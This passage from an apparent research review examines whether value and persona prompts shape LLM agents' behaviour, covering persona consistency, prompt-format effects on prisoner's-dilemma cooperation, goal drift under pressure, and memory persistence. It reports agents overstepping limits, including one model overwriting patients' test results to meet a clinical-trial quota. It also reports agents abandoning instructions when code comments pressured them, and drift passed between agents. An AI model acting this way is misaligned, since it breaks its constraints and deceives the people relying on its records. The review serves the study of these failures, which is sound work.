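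For example, suppose the personas talk on average 29% of the time in the medical story, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 6% of the time in the computer story, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A persona that talks 34% of the time in the medical story and 9% in the computer story scores +1 in both. A persona's index is the average of three correlations, one for each pair of stories, between its 16 scores in one story and its 16 scores in the other. The index is near 1 if the persona differs from the others in the same ways in every story, and near 0 or negative if those differences change with the story.

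Whether a persona carries over to a new story depends on the model as well as on the persona. The conversational persona had the highest average, but its index was 0.80 for Llama, 0.29 for GPT-OSS and 0.22 for GPT-4o. A confident, decisive persona scored 0.73 for Llama and −0.15 for GPT-OSS. When the persona labels were shuffled at random, 5% of the results were above 0.33. At least five of Llama's personas were above that level, compared with one of GPT-OSS's and none of GPT-4o's.

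These results look more favourable to personas than the classifier's near-chance score at recognizing them in a new story. When trained on the computer story and tested on the medical one, the classifier labelled 96.7% of sessions as the conversational persona, probably because almost every persona talks a lot in the medical story. A classifier that gives every session the same label will be right 10% of the time, however much the personas differ. The near-chance score therefore shows that the story changed behaviour enough to cause these errors, but not that the personas had no lasting influence.

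The same problem affects the team's proposed remedy of using only the most consistent personas. Keeping the best five raised the classifier's accuracy to about 21%, but if the conversational persona is among them, labelling every session with it would be right 20% of the time. With the best three, accuracy was about 36%, compared with 33% for a single label. Most of the improvement may therefore come from having fewer personas to tell apart.

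### Taking out the action words

Wang and colleagues think that personas carry over from one story to another when their descriptions point to a particular action. They call a measure of behaviour an anchor for a persona if the persona differs from the average in the same direction in all three stories. The number of anchors accounts for 65% of the variation in the consistency index, but the two are related almost by definition, since both measure whether the same differences recur. The number of action words in each description is a fairer test, and it did not significantly predict how well personas transferred. One persona, which skims and trusts its first impressions, ranked second for consistency even though its description has no action words.

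An experiment with GPT-4o provides better evidence on the effect of wording. The original conversational persona prefers learning "through conversation and discussion". A reworded version values "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making", which is meant to describe the same person without naming an action. Over 63 sessions with each version, the consistency index fell 95%, from 0.22 with the original to 0.01 with the reworded version.

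That percentage overstates the effect. The starting value of 0.22 was already below the 0.33 that shuffling the labels sometimes produces. Most of the fall came from one pair of stories, the computer fault and the detective case, whose correlation dropped from 0.76 to 0.22. The rewrite also replaced plain English with jargon, so the model may have had more trouble working out what to do. A description such as "You think best in company" would avoid both the action words and the jargon.

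Even with the jargon, the agent talked more than the average persona in all three stories, by 0.12 to 0.34 standard deviations. The action words in the original wording made the effect stronger, raising the range to 0.31 to 0.88.

The team repeated the experiment with a persona that wants to examine every source once, and the persona's index fell from 0.86 to 0.37. This fall is hard to interpret because the same persona, with the same model, had an index of about 0 rather than 0.86 in the main experiment.

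Naming the action explicitly didn't remove the story's influence either. In another 63 sessions, rules required GPT-4o to spend at least 60% of its actions on one activity, either reading, talking or testing. The share of the required action rose in eight of the nine combinations of rule and story. The exception was the rule to run tests in the detective story, which had no effect. With the rules, the share of the required action still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 points without them.

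### One persona in three layouts

Ye and colleagues wrote their payoff-maximizing persona in three layouts. The prose version describes a strategic player in two sentences. The list version has the heading "Persona profile" and four bullet points, including "Study opponent for exploitable patterns". The table version puts the same four phrases next to labels such as "Goal" and "Strategy".

Two copies of the same model, with the same layout, played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and the team ran each condition 30 times. GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was 98% with prose, 97% with a table and 23% with a list. Changing from prose to a list also lowered cooperation by 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.3 for DeepSeek V3.2.

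The prose and the list don't have exactly the same content. The prose describes what kind of participant the agent is and mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list gives four commands, including "Stay strategic and competitive". That command might make an agent more combative, but it can't explain GPT-5.2's low cooperation with the list, because the table contains the same command and GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated 63 points more with the table than with the list. Gemini behaved almost identically with both, and cooperated about 36 points less than with the prose. So the change from description to commands may have mattered for Gemini, while GPT-5.2 and Claude responded to the layout or the labels.

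The persona may have been unusually sensitive because its goal doesn't determine which move to make. An agent that wants the highest long-term payoff has reason to cooperate with a partner that cooperates in return and to exploit one that doesn't, so small cues could change its choice. The experiment doesn't show whether a prompt about fairness, which favours one move more clearly, would be as sensitive.

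A persona's layout can also affect whom an agent interacts with, and the direction of the effect can differ between models. Ye and colleagues had 100 agents discuss AI regulation on a simulated social network for 15 rounds, with personas written in prose or as bullet points. The share of replies and reposts directed to agents with different views was 5.2 percentage points higher with prose than with bullet points for GPT-5.2, but 7.4 points lower for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

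### Fixed opponents and copies

To measure how much interaction adds to the effect, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, always cooperating, always defecting and choosing at random. For each strategy, they measured how much cooperation changed between two layouts, ignoring direction, and averaged the four results. They subtracted this average from the change in cooperation when two copies of the model played each other. They call a positive difference amplification, meaning that the layout mattered more against a copy, and a negative difference attenuation.

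Switching the prompt from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 percentage points against a copy of itself and by an average of 27 points against the fixed strategies. The table compares all four models.

| Model | Prose to list: copy | Prose to list: fixed | Gap | Prose to table: copy | Prose to table: fixed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75 | 27 | +48 | 1 | 59 | −58 |
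| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 32 | +46 | 14 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 7 | +29 | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 10 | −9 | 8 | 6 | +2 |

Changing from prose to a list produces amplification in three models and attenuation in DeepSeek. Changing from prose to a table produces attenuation in GPT-5.2 and Claude, while DeepSeek's gap is too small to distinguish from zero. The same model can therefore show amplification for one format change and attenuation for another. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only against a copy of itself would conclude that the table works as well as the prose, although the two lead to very different play against fixed strategies.

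The size of the gap also depends on which fixed strategies the experimenters include. Against an opponent that always defects, a strategic player will soon defect whatever the layout, which lowers the average for fixed opponents and makes amplification look larger. Tit-for-tat alone would be a closer comparison with a copy, because it is the only one of the four strategies that responds to the agent's moves.

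A more serious problem is that the agents received different descriptions of their opponents. The prompt described a fixed opponent as following an unknown "fixed external policy", and a copy as another model-driven player "with the same prompt framing". This difference alone could change how an agent plays. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, a 2026 study of similarity signals, found that models can become more cooperative when given signs that the other player resembles them.

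Ye and colleagues' own results suggest that the descriptions mattered. In their earlier paper, GPT-5.2 played against an opponent that always cooperates and earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the largest possible difference (5 points instead of 3), so with the table GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round, including the first. With the same table, it cooperated in 97% of rounds against a copy of itself. The opponent's behaviour could not have influenced the first move, so at least part of the difference must come from the prompt. To measure the effect of feedback alone, an experiment would have to describe both kinds of opponent to the agent in the same way.

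### The numbers and instructions around a persona

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number can even reverse a persona's effect, although it leaves the best strategy unchanged. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that when the stakes were fractions of a point, several models could cooperate more when instructed to be selfish than when instructed to be cooperative. In the study of similarity signals, multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. The findings are compatible, since very small stakes may cause a problem that large ones don't. A team could easily test the same prompt with payoffs in points, cents and dollars.

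In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which described strategic situations as realistic scenarios, models played more selfishly when explicit payoffs were added. A fairness prompt might therefore seem weaker in a numerical game than in a negotiation described in words. In a game where two players had to pick the same option without communicating, shuffling the options lowered success by an average of 10.5 percentage points, so some of the models' apparent coordination came from an option's position on the list.

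The general instructions also affected play in Ye and colleagues' study. In a separate test, they gave GPT-5.2 the prose persona and varied the description of the game. Describing the moves as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person raised cooperation by 19.3 percentage points over the standard description. Cooperation with the standard description was therefore at most 80.7%, compared with 98.2% for the same persona in the layout experiment. The instructions for the two experiments differed in several ways. For example, the standard description set the goal of maximizing total points, while the layout experiment's prompt asked for a reasonable action.

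The way a prompt describes repeated play can have a still larger effect. In *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026), changing the wording and position of the text about repeated play raised cooperation from 0 of 40 cases to 37 of 40. In 640 single-round games with GPT-4.1, by contrast, rewording changed cooperation by less than 1 percentage point on average. In one of the study's conditions, adding any of its personas reversed the model's choice. The study did not test meaningless text of the same length, so the presence of extra text may have mattered more than the persona it described.

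### Cases where rewording made little difference

Some prompts are less sensitive to wording than this. When Huang and colleagues asked models to answer as someone who holds a given value, they used five wordings of the instruction, each revised by a different model. Accuracy varied by an average of only 1.7% between wordings. Their task was easier because the options had been written to express particular values and no opponent could magnify a small difference. Accuracy was also measured over thousands of questions, so changes in individual answers could have cancelled out.

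*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compared advice from a model playing a native speaker of a language with advice the model wrote in that language, using 100 questions, 12 languages and two models. Rewording the persona didn't change the direction of the main differences, but it changed their size and sometimes whether they were statistically significant. A study that tests only one wording may therefore misjudge the size of an effect even if it gets the direction right.

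The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma suggests that wording matters most when the prompt leaves the choice open. If one option plainly expresses benevolence, most ways of asking for benevolence will lead to it. An instruction to maximize long-term payoff could justify either cooperating or defecting, so the model has to rely on something else. This is a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and tasks. An experimenter could test it by giving the same models several wordings of one value prompt, both when the value clearly favours one action and when it doesn't.

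### An audit card for claims about agents

Ye and colleagues propose a checklist, the Social Simulation Audit Card, for deciding how much a result can support. Researchers first state their claim and which part of it must hold, such as the direction of an effect. They then list the features of the experiment they could change and decide which are relevant to the claim. The story around a negotiation may be relevant, because people also behave differently in different settings, but whether the prompt uses bullet points should not be. Before seeing any results, they choose the alternatives to test, the models, the number of runs and the largest change they will tolerate. Finally, they report the size of every effect and limit the claim accordingly.

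The card allows four verdicts. A claim is robust if it holds under every change tested, scope-limited if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions, implementation-sensitive if an irrelevant choice changes the conclusion, and inconclusive if the tests are too few or too imprecise. Ye and colleagues test the claim that GPT-5.2's agents cooperate stably. They judge it implementation-sensitive because the persona's layout had a 75-point effect. Changing how the prompt presented the game's history had an effect of up to 6.2 points, which may be acceptable, depending on the limit set in advance.

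An audit's result can also depend on how researchers analyse the data. In the team's earlier paper, showing GPT-5.2's agents more posts significantly increased clustering among like-minded agents in the simulated network, while making the agents active more often did not. The later paper reports the opposite for both changes. The two papers used different statistical tests, so a team that adopts the card should also choose its analysis in advance.

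### Concrete actions and abstract values

Judging by these results, a value prompt is more likely to work across tasks if it names an action, but the more actions it names, the closer it comes to a set of behavioural rules. The value prompts that Yehudai and colleagues used are quite abstract. Their power prompt, for example, doesn't mention any way of gaining power.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) supports the same conclusion outside games, with a randomized trial of an agent that guided people through reflection exercises. The agent mostly followed rules that could be checked by counting. In one part of the study, 72% of its replies kept to a two-sentence limit, and it used the scripted ending in 98% of sessions. Instructions about its manner, such as not being too agreeable, had only a partial effect or none. The evidence on how often it challenged people is the weakest, because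 the human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge.

Some values may also be harder to express as actions. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) retrained three small models to give low ratings to descriptions of one Schwartz value at a time, then had them judge everyday conflicts from Reddit. For five of the seven values with enough data, including achievement and security, all three models' judgements shifted in the expected direction. For conformity, all three shifted slightly the other way, even though the models' ratings of conformity had changed. Training on descriptions of actions generally transferred better than training on descriptions of restraint or deference. The study didn't test prompts, but they could have the same difficulty, since valuing conformity often means not doing something.

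A developer can combine the two approaches by stating a value and adding a few examples of what it implies. The prompt could say that the hospital's buyer cares about fairness and so, for example, opens by offering to split the savings. To find out whether stating the value adds anything, the developer should compare this prompt with one that contains only the example, in a situation the example doesn't cover. Suppose a supplier makes an arithmetic mistake in the hospital's favour. If the buyer points out the mistake more often with the full prompt than with the example alone, and still does so when the developer rewords the prompt, the statement about fairness is affecting more than the opening offer.

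## Does the effect last through long interactions and under pressure?

An agent that isn't following its assigned values at the end of a long task may have stopped during the task, or it may never have followed them. A reminder might help an agent that followed them at first, but repeating a prompt that never worked probably won't. Experimenters have to measure behaviour at the start as well as at the end to distinguish the two cases.

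### Values that never appear

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,238 personas from answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs. Each persona included a respondent's age, country, religion, job and other details, along with a position on each of two scales. The first scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational values, such as science and autonomy. The second runs from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance and creativity. A persona could be at either end of a scale or in the middle.

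The agents argued in pairs about topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. They held nearly 4,000 conversations, about six per agent, and a summary of each one went into the agent's memory. Gemini 3 Flash judged which values each agent had expressed in its first two conversations and over its whole history. Under the strict standard, an agent was faithful only if it clearly leaned the way described in its persona. Under the lenient standard, a balanced position also counted as faithful.

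| Model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Faithful at the start (lenient) | Later drift (strict) | Later drift (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Agents with moderate values were the hardest to portray accurately. The most common error was portraying a traditional persona, balanced between survival and self-expression, as focused on survival. This happened to 13% of all agents with GPT-4o and about 21% with the other two models. The topics may have contributed, because it is hard to discuss crop prices or unemployment benefits without mentioning economic security.

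The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, is another source of error. Two people rated 40 of the conversations, and their agreement with the judge was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of them agreed with it much more than the other did (0.67 against 0.35). GPT-5.2, the other candidate for judge, reached only 0.10. The judge's mistakes probably make agents look less faithful than they were, since a random rating is more likely to differ from the assigned position than to match it. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate.

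The low drift rates are also less reassuring than they look, because drift here means a change from how the agent began, whether or not it began with the right values. An agent that should be secular but argues for tradition in all six conversations counts as stable. The share of initially faithful agents that later changed would be more useful, and the published rates set an upper limit on it. If every agent that drifted had been faithful at the start, the strict figures would imply that 4% of GPT-4o's faithful agents lost their values, 9% of Gemini's and 20% of Gemma's.

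The method also favours a finding of stability. The judge rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single reply, which encourages consistent ratings. The material it rated also overlaps, since the first two conversations make up about a third of the average history. In addition, the agents' instructions described values as "deeply ingrained" and changing only with time.

### Biography and speaking style

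Atif and colleagues then removed the demographic details and kept only the values. GPT-4o's strict faithfulness rose from 44% to 71% and Gemini's from 45% to 68%. Gemma's rose from 32% to 39%, which could be chance with only 82 agents. A biography may bring in the model's assumptions about, say, an elderly farmer, which then compete with the stated values. But some of the improvement may come from an easier mix of personas, because the 82 agents tested without biographies were chosen to cover the combinations of values fairly evenly, while the full group contained more people with moderate values. Running the same 82 agents with their biographies would show how much of the improvement comes from removing them.

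Speaking style also had a large effect. The experimenters randomly assigned each agent to be persuasive, receptive to other views, both or neither. A persuasive style multiplied the odds of being unfaithful by about 3.3 for Gemini and Gemma and by 5.0 for GPT-4o. If half of the agents in the comparison group were unfaithful, multiplying the odds by 5 would mean that 83% of the persuasive agents were unfaithful.

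The researchers suggest that trying to persuade brings out a model's generic way of arguing, at the expense of its persona. However, the comparison group appears to be the agents that were both persuasive and receptive, so the less faithful agents differed in being unreceptive. With GPT-4o and Gemini, agents that were neither persuasive nor receptive were also less faithful. Unreceptive agents had instructions to demand evidence and logical consistency, which a judge could easily mistake for secular-rational values. In that case, the style would have directly contradicted the value prompt.

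### Personas that fade

Other experiments start with a persona that works at first and track it over time. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models, including Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personas of eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000. They generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, cut each one off at ten points, and asked the same test questions each time.

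As the dialogues went on, the models played their characters less faithfully on every measure. Fidelity fell faster when the user wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, than when the user interviewed the character about itself. The models returned to their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic. Their answers about personality moved towards those of the same model without a persona, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. The characters also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, as the models do without a persona. Larger models lost less of the persona, but even the largest lost some. All the dialogues fitted well within the models' context limits, so the persona was still in context when the models stopped following it.

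Fading may not continue indefinitely. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that models' departure from their instructions levelled off in rewriting tasks and a benchmark of multi-turn tasks. Gradual fading is also not the only pattern. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed, with no clear link to how full its context was. An experimenter who ran each condition only two or three times could miss such a collapse.

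### Trading under pressure

For agents that use tools, researchers usually study goal drift, where an agent moves away from an objective in its system prompt. These objectives are more concrete than most values, so they should be easier to follow. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents act as portfolio managers and told them to either maximize profits or minimize the emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news stories and stakeholder emails containing arguments for the other goal but no orders to switch to it.

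The drift score was how far the share of the budget spent on stocks matching the goal fell, compared with a run without pressure. Four older models scored between 0.51 and 0.93, where 1 is complete drift, under a plain instruction to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 under the emissions goal. A stronger prompt, with the assigned goal described as the agent's "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the other, almost eliminated drift in this test.

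The prompt was less effective when the agents had to pursue profit before returning to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though in the hardest condition it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. Failing to sell was the more common error in all four models. The models that drifted most were also the most likely to name the wrong goal when asked, so the agents' answers matched their behaviour here, unlike in many of the questionnaire studies.

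Arike and colleagues tested three explanations for the drift. The first was the growing distance from the system prompt, but replacing the first phase with filler text of the same length usually produced far less drift. They then restored the user's messages and replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The more of these the agent saw, the more it drifted. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier replies, although most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The third explanation was that some models are better at reminding themselves of their goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued sessions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, and Claude drifted more when it continued GPT-4o mini's, but most of these differences were not statistically significant either.

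*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. But when these models took over a session in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. Changing models halfway through a task, or handing work from one agent to another, could therefore pass on the first agent's mistakes.

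The history could even outweigh a new system prompt. The experimenters rewrote the prompt to call for lower emissions after 15 quarters of profit maximization. Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept maximizing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude usually switched when it could reason first.

Models also differed when a user openly contradicted the system prompt. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning mostly did what the user asked. Following the system prompt in this test did not predict resistance to drift. Gemini mostly followed the user here, but it resisted the emails and followed the rewritten prompt.

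Holding on to an assigned goal is not always good. In a second test by the same team, agents ordered the queue in an emergency room and had to put insured patients first. Critically ill patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step, and administrators urged the agents to go by medical need. Most of the newer models kept putting the insured first for all 45 steps. This counts as success in the experiment, but many people would want the agent to object.

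### When the prompt opposes a model's own values

Those agents kept a goal that conflicts with ordinary medical ethics, but a model's trained values sometimes override a prompted goal. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 complete 12 programming tasks in a row. The system prompt told the agent to favour one side of a conflict, for example by keeping personal data identifiable because that would make it more useful. Comments in the code contained arguments for the other side. The researchers ran each condition ten times and used a program to check the code for violations.

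When the prompt put efficiency above security and comments in the code argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke its instructions more and more often, and in every run from the ninth task on. When the prompt favoured security and the comments argued for efficiency, it hardly ever did. Claude Haiku 4.5 likewise gave up usefulness in favour of privacy, and convenience in favour of security. It rarely broke any instruction when the code contained no such comments, so the number of tasks alone made little difference. Grok was an exception, as it sometimes abandoned a prompt that protected privacy.

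Saebo and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the values that models acquire in training, but part of it may come from how the comments were written. The strongest comments were presented as mandatory post-audit notices, effective immediately. An agent that obeyed one may have treated it as a change in company policy made after its system prompt was written. It is also easier to write a convincing legal order to protect personal data than one to expose it, so the pressure in the two directions may not have been equal.

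A performance target can lead a model to act against a value it would normally support. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; since updated with 2026 models) gave agents ethical or legal constraints in the system prompt and a target in the user's request. In one scenario, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial had to respect the medical criteria and invite at least 50 eligible patients a day, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' test results as probable typing errors and overwrote them with values low enough to qualify.

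Twelve models worked through 40 such scenarios, with up to 50 steps in each. Each scenario had two versions, one that demanded the result from the agent and one that only made clear how much depended on it. A panel of models judged whether the agent had intentionally broken a constraint. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in none of its 80 runs, GPT-5.5 in 21%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 44% and Grok 4.20 in 63%. Grok's rate rose from 56% to 69% when the result was demanded, but GPT-5.5's fell from 25% to 17.5%.

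These rates don't show how much the system prompt contributed, because every scenario included the constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 might have refused to falsify medical records without being told to. Measuring the prompt's effect would require running the same scenarios without the ethical sentences. A low rate also doesn't necessarily reflect good values. Llama 4 Maverick broke constraints in only 16% of runs, fewer than GPT-5.5, but its average severity score was more than twice as high (1.68 against 0.71). Many of its other runs must therefore have received the middling scores that the judges used for negligence.

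### Restoring a prompt after memory has built up

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and these can preserve the effects of an old prompt. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with GPT-4.1 mini. The original self-description described a careful agent that admits uncertainty, and Tallam edited it to describe a decisive agent that gives few caveats. With the edited description in place, the agent received five requests from users who wanted speed and confidence, and it chose what to store in its memory. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memory. GPT-4.1 used scales from 1 to 7 to score the agent's advice on five risky decisions, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix.

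| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memory | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memory | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memory | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memory kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Restoring the description lowered the score for decisive style only from 7.0 to 5.4, compared with an original score of 2.0. Tallam expresses this as a hysteresis ratio, the fraction of a change that remains after its cause is reversed. The agent had moved 5.0 points from its original style and was still 3.4 points away, so the ratio is 3.4 / 5.0, or 0.68. A ratio of 0 would mean a full return to the original behaviour, and 1 would mean that restoring the description had no effect. The ratio varies by measure and is 0.94 for thoroughness, which barely recovered.

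Tallam calls the experiment preliminary, and it used only one small model and five decisions. The users had asked the agent to remember that their team values speed, so an agent with those notes may simply have been respecting their wishes. The experiment did not test whether the original, careful agent would have stored similar notes and become just as decisive after hearing the same requests. It therefore shows that memory can outweigh a self-description, but not that the temporary edit caused the lasting change. A developer who corrects a value prompt should still check what the agent stored under the old one.

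Memory can also make a preference last where it shouldn't apply. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' memories, then gave the agents professional tasks to which those traits were irrelevant. In all eight models, the traits affected the tool settings the agents chose. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Telling the agents to guard against this did not fully solve the problem.

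### Reminders and corrections

The simplest remedy for fading is to repeat the prompt. Dongre and colleagues found that reminding models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of reminder on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, the models played a student with moderate or severe ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four models rated the student's symptoms after every four turns, on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

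The reminder was either the full persona or two sentences telling the model to remember it. It came on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far from its starting point. In another condition, a second model identified which symptoms had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific correction. The last column of the table shows how much the rate of decline fell once the reminders could take effect.

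| Remedy | First score | Last score | Slower decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, when needed | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when needed | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction, when needed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, which had no significant effect on the students with moderate symptoms. Sending reminders only after the score had moved was no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule. Each reminder stayed in the model's input for only one reply, and its benefit was brief. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals in which the model received the full persona again and fell by 5.2 points over the other intervals,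 although these include the steep decline at the start.

Some of the decline may not be a failure. The raters saw only the latest four turns, and a real student with ADHD might also show fewer symptoms once the conversation had moved on from lessons and homework. Without human conversations for comparison, it is hard to say what the right final score would be.

The 87% figure needs the most caution. The model that wrote the corrections received the student's score on each of the 18 items in the rating scale, and the same items were then used to judge whether the corrections worked, so the corrections may have been tailored to the test. They were also closer to behavioural rules than to a persona, since they specified which behaviour to show in the next reply.

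No one has yet tested any of these remedies with a value prompt on an agent that uses tools. For the hospital's buyer, a second model could check recent offers for fairness and send a correction when they became too one-sided. A good test would judge the buyer on something the second model never sees, such as whether the buyer tells a supplier that an invoice is too low. It should also include a comparison buyer that receives messages just as often but with no mention of fairness, because any interruption might make an agent reread its instructions.

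## How should an experiment across models, personas and opponents be designed?

A developer can check whether one prompt works on one agent with a few comparisons, but testing whether value prompts work in general requires varying models, prompts and opponents together, because each can change the effect of the others. The repeated prisoner's dilemma suits such an experiment, and a small research group could afford the version described here.

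The experiment combines six models, 13 prompt conditions and four opponents, which makes 312 cells. Each cell has 30 matches, for a total of 9,360. After every round the match has a 90% chance of continuing, so it lasts ten rounds on average and neither player knows which round is the last. The experimenters draw 30 match lengths at the start and reuse them in every cell, so that no prompt gets longer matches by luck. The instructions call cooperating K and defecting M, and half of the matches list M first. The outcome is the percentage of rounds in which the agent cooperates. The experiment takes about 117,000 moves, each of which is a call to a model.

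The models should come from several companies, because six versions of one model would reveal little about other models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts the same network at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, so the experimenters should pick one level for each model and keep it throughout.

### What each prompt rules out

Four of the prompts come in three wordings each, which makes 12 conditions, and the thirteenth has no prompt at all.

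| Condition | Example | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | – | The model would have played this way anyway |
| Neutral text | "You live in a small town on a river, where the market opens early and a train leaves every half hour." | Any added text changes play |
| Prosocial value | "You want the people you deal with to do well, and their gains matter to you as much as your own." | – |
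| Self-interested value | "You want to do well for yourself, and the gains of the people you deal with matter very little to you." | Any mention of values changes play in the same way |
| Explicit rule | "Choose K in every round, whatever the other player does." | No prompt could change play in this set-up |

The effect of the prosocial value is the cooperation rate with the prosocial prompt minus the rate with the neutral prompt, which has the same number of words. Comparing the prosocial prompt with no prompt would mix the effect of the value with the effect of having any prompt, which was a problem in one of the experiments described earlier.

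The explicit rule shows whether a prompt can affect play at all. If a model follows the rule in nearly every round but the prosocial value doesn't change its play, the model has evidently processed its system prompt and the program has recorded its moves correctly. If the model breaks the rule too, the value's lack of effect may come from a fault in the experiment.

The condition without a prompt also shows how far each model could move. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* compared models without value profiles in the Centipede Game and found that behaviour seemed to depend more on the model than on the version of the game or the prompt. GPT-5.4 Nano, for instance, took the pot almost every time at most of its turns. A model that already cooperates in 98% of rounds has almost no room to respond to a prosocial prompt, so a small effect on that model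 is weak evidence that the prompt is ineffective.

### What each opponent adds

The two value prompts should produce the most different behaviour against an opponent that always cooperates. A self-interested agent gains 2 points per round by defecting, while an agent that cares about the other player has a reason to cooperate anyway.

An opponent that always defects tests how an agent responds to mistreatment. Even an agent that cares about others may stop cooperating after a few losses, so similar scores under both value prompts would not mean the prompts had failed.

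A tit-for-tat opponent separates self-interest from aggression, because an agent earns more by always cooperating with it than by always defecting. If the self-interested prompt lowers cooperation against this opponent, the agent is probably acting like a selfish person even though this lowers its own score.

When an agent plays against a copy of itself, both players have the same model and prompt, so changing the prompt changes how both behave, and the result measures their joint behaviour. Adding matches against a copy with a neutral prompt would show how much of the effect comes from the agent's own prompt.

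All four opponents should have the same description, such as "another player". This lets the experimenters check, without extra runs, whether the text reveals who the opponent is. In the first round the agent has no information about its opponent, so its cooperation rate should be the same against all four, apart from chance. A larger difference means that something in the text identifies the opponent.

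### Three wordings of each prompt

Each prompt needs several wordings because layout alone had a large effect on some models in the experiments by Ye and colleagues. The first wording of the prosocial prompt doesn't correspond to the first wording of the self-interested one, so estimating "the effect of wording 1" across both would be meaningless. Statisticians call such wordings nested within values. But if every value appeared as prose, a list and a table, switching to a list would be the same change for each value, and the experimenters could estimate its effect across all of them.

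Nesting matters because the three wordings are a small sample of the many ways to express a value. Suppose the effects of different wordings of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each wording shifts the result by the same amount on every model. The difference between two prompts with three wordings each then has a standard error of 10 × √(2/3), or 8.2 points, before counting any other source of error. Adding more wordings would reduce this error, but adding more runs or models would not.

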